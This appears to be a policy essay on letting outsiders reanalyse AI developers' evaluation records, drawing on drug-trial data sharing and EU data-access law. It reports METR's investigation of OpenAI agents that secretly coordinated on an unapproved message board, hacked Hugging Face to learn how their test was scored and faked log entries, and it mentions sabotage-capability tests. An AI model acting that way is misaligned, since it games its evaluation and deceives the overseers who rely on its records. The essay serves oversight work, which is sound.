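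It also objected to the use of a staff survey to show that the model couldn't replace a junior researcher. According to the risk report, none of the 16 participants thought it could do so within three months, even with better tools. The system card, but not the risk report, disclosed that five had first said this was likely or already possible, and had changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them.

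Some of the private answers persuaded METR to drop or soften its objections. In another, Anthropic disclosed that an experiment on the model's ability to carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably less capable at this than reported. This slightly reassured METR about the model but made it more suspicious of the report's other experiments.

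Anthropic revised its report after reading METR's draft review but kept the same conclusion. METR then removed two significant objections and six minor ones. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions and recommends the review of the original. Publishing both was a good safeguard, because the later review alone wouldn't have shown readers how much the first version needed fixing.

METR has worked this way more than once. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered two earlier Claude models. In May 2026 it again published original and updated reviews, this time of Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating AI research.

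### The investigation of OpenAI's agents

METR got much closer to the raw records in August 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the team's access to OpenAI's records grew. The team was supposed to spend two days at OpenAI and started with about 285 transcripts, which the company had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited it back twice and supplied a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts, plus more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. METR says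 the extra data led it to expand and revise its report significantly. Without the return visits, the report would have relied on a sample chosen by the company under investigation.

The team concluded that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unapproved message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them took part in the attack, which they seem to have launched mainly to learn how the test scored them.

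The team couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly or question the main model involved, which OpenAI had also made unavailable to its own researchers. The seven questions OpenAI and METR had agreed on didn't cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI limited the review to 7–13 July. METR gives the start date as 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts it read were from 7 July or later.

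Even complete transcripts would have had two weaknesses. First, the agents had faked entries in roughly 7% of them, apparently as small experiments. Drug trial records can also be falsified, but by staff rather than by the drug being tested. Second, the transcripts were so long that the team had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. These AI analysts made mistakes that the team didn't notice for some time, and they often interpreted the behavior of the agents they were studying charitably. The analysts ran on a model that had taken part in the incident.

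OpenAI let METR describe the scope and terms of the investigation but could remove any other non-public information. OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and METR changed the emphasis and tone in response. METR took no payment apart from the credits. It admitted that it was aware while writing that its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again.

METR published findings that were embarrassing to OpenAI and was open about the limits of its work. Some commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, an online post of the report, therefore went a little too far when they argued that nobody should call it independent. But the teams that reanalysed Medtronic's bone graft trials had a stronger claim to independence, because Yale acted as an intermediary between them and the company.

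It's hard to tell whether METR changed OpenAI's conclusions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published the same day as METR's, says METR's assessment informed the company's own analysis. OpenAI had already given a public account at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, but METR's first visit had ended on 31 July, so that account may also have reflected METR's early work. METR didn't see OpenAI's report in advance or check its claims.

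### How much item-level data is public

Developers still mostly publish overall scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that every benchmark run produces item-level results, but that testers routinely discard them after calculating the score and rarely share them. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), system cards often mention outside assessors only in general terms and give little detail about the assessors' methods.

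Researchers have begun to collect the available test records. The position paper on item-level data introduced OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to about 160,000 test items. It draws partly on existing public collections, such as Stanford's HELM, so it is useful for finding bad questions but can't replace the records behind a developer's own claims.

Every Eval Ever is broader but less detailed. By May 2026 it held more than 200,000 overall results, which contributors had gathered from 31 incompatible formats and converted into a single one. Results for individual test items go in an optional extra file. The format also records whether the developer or an outsider ran the test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) uses the same distinction to show how many of a model's results come from its developer, and sets scores from different organisations side by side.

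Comparing overall scores can reveal a disagreement but not explain it. Two groups once tested the same Llama model on the same benchmark and got 63.7% and 48.8%, because their software worded the questions and extracted the answers differently. Batzner and colleagues traced some disagreements to their causes by rerunning 14 HELM tests on three models and comparing the answers with the official records item by item. On one test, the official records for some models contained only empty answers, which had scored zero, while the rerun produced real ones. On another, the original run and the rerun had used different questions. From the overall scores alone, either problem could have been mistaken for a difference in the models' performance.

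Other proposals specify what a report should contain. *EvalCards* (2025) asks developers to state the prompts, the scoring method, and the languages they tested. Masters and colleagues want each published score to come with the full record of every run, the grading rule, and a list of what the score leaves out. These disclosures would have exposed HAL's ungraded runs immediately.

If all the test questions are published, developers may train later models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the test then stops measuring ability. This is a reason to withhold some questions, but publishing the settings doesn't create the same risk, and they are often missing too. Across the 31 formats in Every Eval Ever, an average of only 23% of results included the model's temperature.

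## What a data-sharing platform for AI tests would require

A version of YODA for AI tests would have to provide data within days or weeks, because a developer can release several models in the time it takes to get data from one drug trial. It would also have to cover tests that the developer never mentioned. The closest existing law is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets researchers request non-public data from very large online services. Its first year shows that researchers can easily have a legal right to data and still receive none.

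### A register of tests

Sponsors have to register most drug trials before starting them, so outsiders can notice when a trial's results are never reported. AI developers have no comparable duty, so Meta could test private variants of its models on Chatbot Arena without visitors knowing.

Each test would need an entry in a register before it is run, giving the model version, tasks, settings, number of attempts and which score the developer plans to report. For a safety test, the entry should also state what result would delay the model's release.

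A drug company can fill in a form for every trial, but an AI developer may test a model every few hours while training it, which is too often to fill in a form for each test. If the register exempted these informal tests, a developer could repeat one privately until it liked the result and then register it. It would be better for the testing software to log every run automatically. Each day the developer could publish a fingerprint of the log, which is a short code calculated from the file. Editing the file changes the code, so outsiders who later received the log could recalculate the code to check whether anyone had altered an earlier entry.

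A fingerprint can't reveal test runs that were never logged. An auditor could look for them by comparing the log with the company's computing records. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists how computing power is allocated among the private information that auditors should see. Small tests use little computing power, so the auditor would still miss some.

Part of a register already exists in Europe, where developers must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The notifications cover models rather than tests, but they provide a date from which the log should start.

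### Which records to deposit

The Digital Services Act never defines "data", even though Article 40 is about access to it. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that companies exploit the gap by narrowing the word to anonymised totals and ready-made datasets. An AI developer could do the same by handing over average scores, so the platform's rules should name the records. For each registered test, these would be:

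- the tasks, the grading instructions and the exact model version
- the settings, the scaffold and the number of attempts
- every transcript, including those from crashed, repeated and ungraded runs
- the score for each item, and who or what gave it
- the code that turned those scores into the published figure

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* recommends releasing much of this, including item content, test conditions and model responses. The ungraded runs matter because they accounted for most of the gap between scaffolds on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Trial packages usually lack code, but AI graders are often programs already, so depositing them would take little extra work.

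Reanalysts wouldn't have to read every transcript. If they drew 300 at random and found none misgraded, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%, however large the test was. But they would have to draw the sample themselves, instead of starting from the company's selection as METR did at OpenAI. Sampling works badly for rare behaviour. Ruling out a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs would take about 30,000 transcripts, so they would need AI tools to search them.

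### Who decides on access

The Digital Services Act has two ways of deciding who gets data. For data that are already public, such as posts, the companies that hold them handle the applications. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, describes inconsistent forms, stalled requests and poor-quality data in the first year. According to Bruns, a media researcher, X rejected about three quarters of its applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters. A gap that wide probably has more to do with the companies than with the quality of the applications, though TikTok may have received better ones.

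National regulators decide on access to private data, and most cases go to Ireland because most of the companies have their European base there. Under the European Commission's detailed rules, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), commercial considerations should change how a company provides data and are not a ground for automatic refusal. An AI platform would need this rule more than any other, since a developer can describe almost any internal record as commercially sensitive.

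But taking the decision away from the companies hasn't been enough. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their team's request for TikTok data about Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the EU's portal opened, and the Irish regulator turned them down on 19 February 2026 because they had failed on five of seven points. Although they all worked at Dutch universities, they couldn't prove that they were researchers because their documents weren't in one of the regulator's official languages.

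Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They had treated the request like a grant application, but it was a legal procedure that requires a university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff. But two of the team had taken part in a pilot of the process, so less experienced applicants would probably have done worse.

Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) quotes an official as saying that no researcher had yet obtained access. In mid-September, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reported from a conference talk that regulators still hadn't approved any applications.

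A data-sharing platform for AI tests should send weak applications back for revision, as YODA does, and should vet each researcher once instead of for every project. Under Article 40, a researcher comparing two companies has to apply separately for each.

### Five months against seven weeks

Google released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026, and Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, described Google's pace as still accelerating. The table compares that pace with the time it takes to get data.

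| Event | Weeks |
|---|---|
| Google releases four models, autumn 2026 | 7 |
| Article 40, deadline for the regulator's decision | 16 |
| CSDR, median wait for trial data in 2021 | 22 |
| Article 40, the same deadline plus the maximum for mediation | 29 |
| British regulator's data demand, from notice to court ruling | At least 34 |

At Google's autumn pace, a developer would release about 12 more models during a wait as long as CSDR's. Google was slower in the summer, when it took 106 days to release four of its cheaper, faster models, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). At that pace, about six more models would come out before an outsider got access to the data.

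The 29-week figure for Article 40 may be too low because it excludes the time a regulator takes to rule on a company's objection before mediation starts. Companies can also go to court, as Meta, TikTok and X did in Britain after Ofcom, the online safety regulator, demanded data about harmful content in February 2026. They lost on 30 October, as The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026) reports. A university team would be in a much weaker position than Ofcom, which is a public authority with legal powers.

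A late reanalysis would still have some use. Developers reuse their tests and grading programs, so an error found in one model's results may affect the next model too. The reanalysis would also show whether a company's reports deserve trust. But it couldn't help anyone decide whether to use a model the developer had already replaced.

### Three ways to save time

Arranging access before release would save the most time. The developer and the platform would sign one contract covering all future models, and the developer would deposit its records as each test finished. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice already have to give regulators a safety report before putting a model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They could deposit the test records on the same day. The developer could release the model before the reanalysis was finished,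 though cautious customers might wait for the results before using it.

The platform would need a standing team that is ready to start work when the records arrive. The team would already know the developer's file formats and have permission to see sensitive material. Liu found the errors in the public agent logs within a few days, so two or three weeks seems a reasonable target for checking a model's main safety tests. The team might get too close to the company, or soften its reports so that companies keep inviting it back. The platform could reduce these risks by choosing which team checks which developer and by rotating the teams. It should also open the records to other approved researchers afterwards, so that they can check the standing team's work.

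Keeping old models working would help with questions that nobody thought of during the original tests. For example, if outsiders suspected that a model had recognised a safety test, they could reword the test and run it again. The developer would have to preserve the model's settings and scaffold as well as the model itself, and protect all of it from theft. The developer would probably insist on running the tests on its own computers. Outsiders would then need proof that it was using the right model, such as a fingerprint of the model file taken at release.

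But reruns can't replace the original records, and outsiders will get those while the model is new only if the developer arranges access early.

### What has to stay closed

Some records could do harm if anyone could download them. Each restriction makes the check weaker in a different way.

| Material | Reason to restrict it | Possible access | Cost to the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets, such as internal tools | Rivals could copy them | Reading on site under a confidentiality agreement | Readers can't see the evidence for a finding |
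| Conversations with users | They may identify people | Secure environment, with names removed | Removing details can hide what happened |
| Hazardous outputs, such as instructions for making a weapon | Someone could follow them | Approved specialists in a secure room | Few people can give a second opinion |
| Test questions | Developers could train models on them | Release once the test has been retired | The public can't judge the questions while the score matters |

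User data should cause less trouble than patient data does in medicine, because most AI tests use invented tasks. But user data become important when a developer makes claims about real use, such as how often its model gives dangerous advice.

Hazardous outputs are harder to share. A transcript in which a model correctly explains how to make a biological weapon is the best evidence that the model is dangerous, but nobody should publish it. Two outside specialists could grade such transcripts separately, without seeing the developer's scores. The public would get the scores and a redacted example. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, already has a template with space for redacted transcripts, model versions and the number of runs.

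A developer could publish a random half of its test questions and keep the rest secret. Outsiders could check the grading on the published half. If later models did much better on that half than on the secret one, that would suggest the published questions had leaked into training.

The platform, not the developer, should decide what to remove from a report. When the developer keeps that power, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with METR, readers can't judge how much the cuts matter. A report should at least state what kind of material is missing and how much. *Evaluation Cards* similarly recommends that developers who can't publish their results explain what other access they offer and what limits remain.

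*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing the most sensitive information to only part of a team, or having an AI model summarise it. The first option seems safer, because someone who sees only a summary cannot find the model's mistakes.

Researchers working in a secure room also need good tools. Under the EU's rules, companies may not restrict the software that researchers use, and whoever runs a secure environment must provide enough computing power for the project. The room would need a capable AI model too, preferably from a developer other than the one being checked.

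### Paying reanalysts and getting an answer

Article 40 gives researchers a way to get data but no funding to analyze it, and it requires them to be independent of commercial interests. An AI platform that worked the same way would probably lead to plenty of new research but very few checks of earlier results, as the medical platforms did.

The Medtronic commission, in which the company paid but Yale chose the teams, is a better model. AI developers could pay a fee for each major release into a fund that the platform controlled. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes safeguards for auditors, such as disclosing financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and a company it audits. These would suit reanalysts too.

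Outsiders can make mistakes, so developers should have a chance to correct factual errors before publication, as *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends. Developers should then have to reply publicly within a fixed time, perhaps thirty days, which is the limit for a drug company's reply when the FDA asks for a new safety warning. The reply should say whether the developer accepts the finding, whether it will correct the score, and, for a safety test, whether the corrected score would have changed its decision to release the model. Any corrected score should appear wherever the original did.

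A conference or journal could require some of this for the papers it publishes. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) makes that case for one of the largest AI conferences. But developers make many of their most important claims in system cards, which they publish themselves, so a conference has little power over those claims.

### What existing rules oblige developers to hand over

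Article 40 will soon apply to an AI developer. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI must comply with the extra duties by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. Search Engine Journal reports that ChatGPT's search function had about 159 million monthly users in the EU, far above the 45 million threshold. OpenAI will have to give vetted researchers access to data and undergo an independent audit every year.

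It's unclear whether those data include records of safety tests. The Commission's rules list the results of pre-launch tests of new features as an example of what researchers can request, and researchers may use data to study whether a company's safety measures work. A researcher could reasonably argue that this covers tests of the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI could reply that the designation covers a search engine, not all of the company's laboratory work. The duty also depends on the size of a service, so it doesn't apply to developers whose chatbots the Commission hasn't designated. ChatGPT was the first chatbot to be designated, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*.

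The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers more developers. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes two exemptions. Companies can skip the outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator.

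Companies could easily come to rely on the second exemption while evaluators are scarce. The European think tank interface wanted them to search for evaluators for four weeks before claiming it. Even without exemptions, the code gives outsiders a chance to test a model, but not to reanalyse the developer's own tests. Signatories must keep their records for at least ten years but need to publish only summaries, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

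The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, could get the records itself. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. It can also commission independent evaluations, so it could pay for a reanalysis as Medtronic did, but whether or not the company being checked agreed.

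American state laws require less. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks and how far outside evaluators were involved. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. Neither law gives researchers a right to transcripts or item-level results, so the result is more documents like system cards.

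Developers' own promises have the same gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's framework 50% for third-party replication because the company promised to publish key test materials but didn't require outsiders to reproduce the results.

### What reanalysis adds to independent tests and audits

Many people who want outside scrutiny of AI would fund something other than reanalysis. Independent testers can test a model themselves without relying on anything the developer recorded. Auditors can also look inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that they interview staff and examine training, security and internal use of models, none of which appears in a test transcript. It argues that publishing information can't be enough, because many important details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret.

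Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests. An independent tester writes 500 new requests and finds that the model refuses 90%. This is worrying, but the new requests may have been harder. A reanalyst then reads the developer's transcripts and discovers that the grader counted an answer as a refusal whenever it began with an apology, even if the model went on to help. With correct grading, the refusal rate on the developer's own test is 91%. An auditor who interviews staff might learn that someone had noticed the problem before release.

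In this example, only the reanalyst can say what was wrong with the published number. The developer can't dismiss the finding by blaming the questions, because they were its own. Other approved researchers can also regrade the same transcripts, whereas with confidential interviews they usually have to trust the auditor's account. A reanalysis may also cost very little, since the records already exist.

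A reanalysis can only be as reliable as the data the company deposits. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of assurance, and only at the highest could auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It considers the top two levels infeasible for now and recommends starting with the first, which reflects the best of current practice. A reanalyst working alone could not rule out deception either, because a developer could delete its worst runs and deposit a tidy but misleading set of files.

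An auditor could help reanalysts most by comparing the deposited data with the test log and the computing records to confirm that the data are complete, as drug inspectors check a trial database against medical records. Independent testers could then spend their time on dangers that the developer hadn't tested for, which reanalysis would not reveal.
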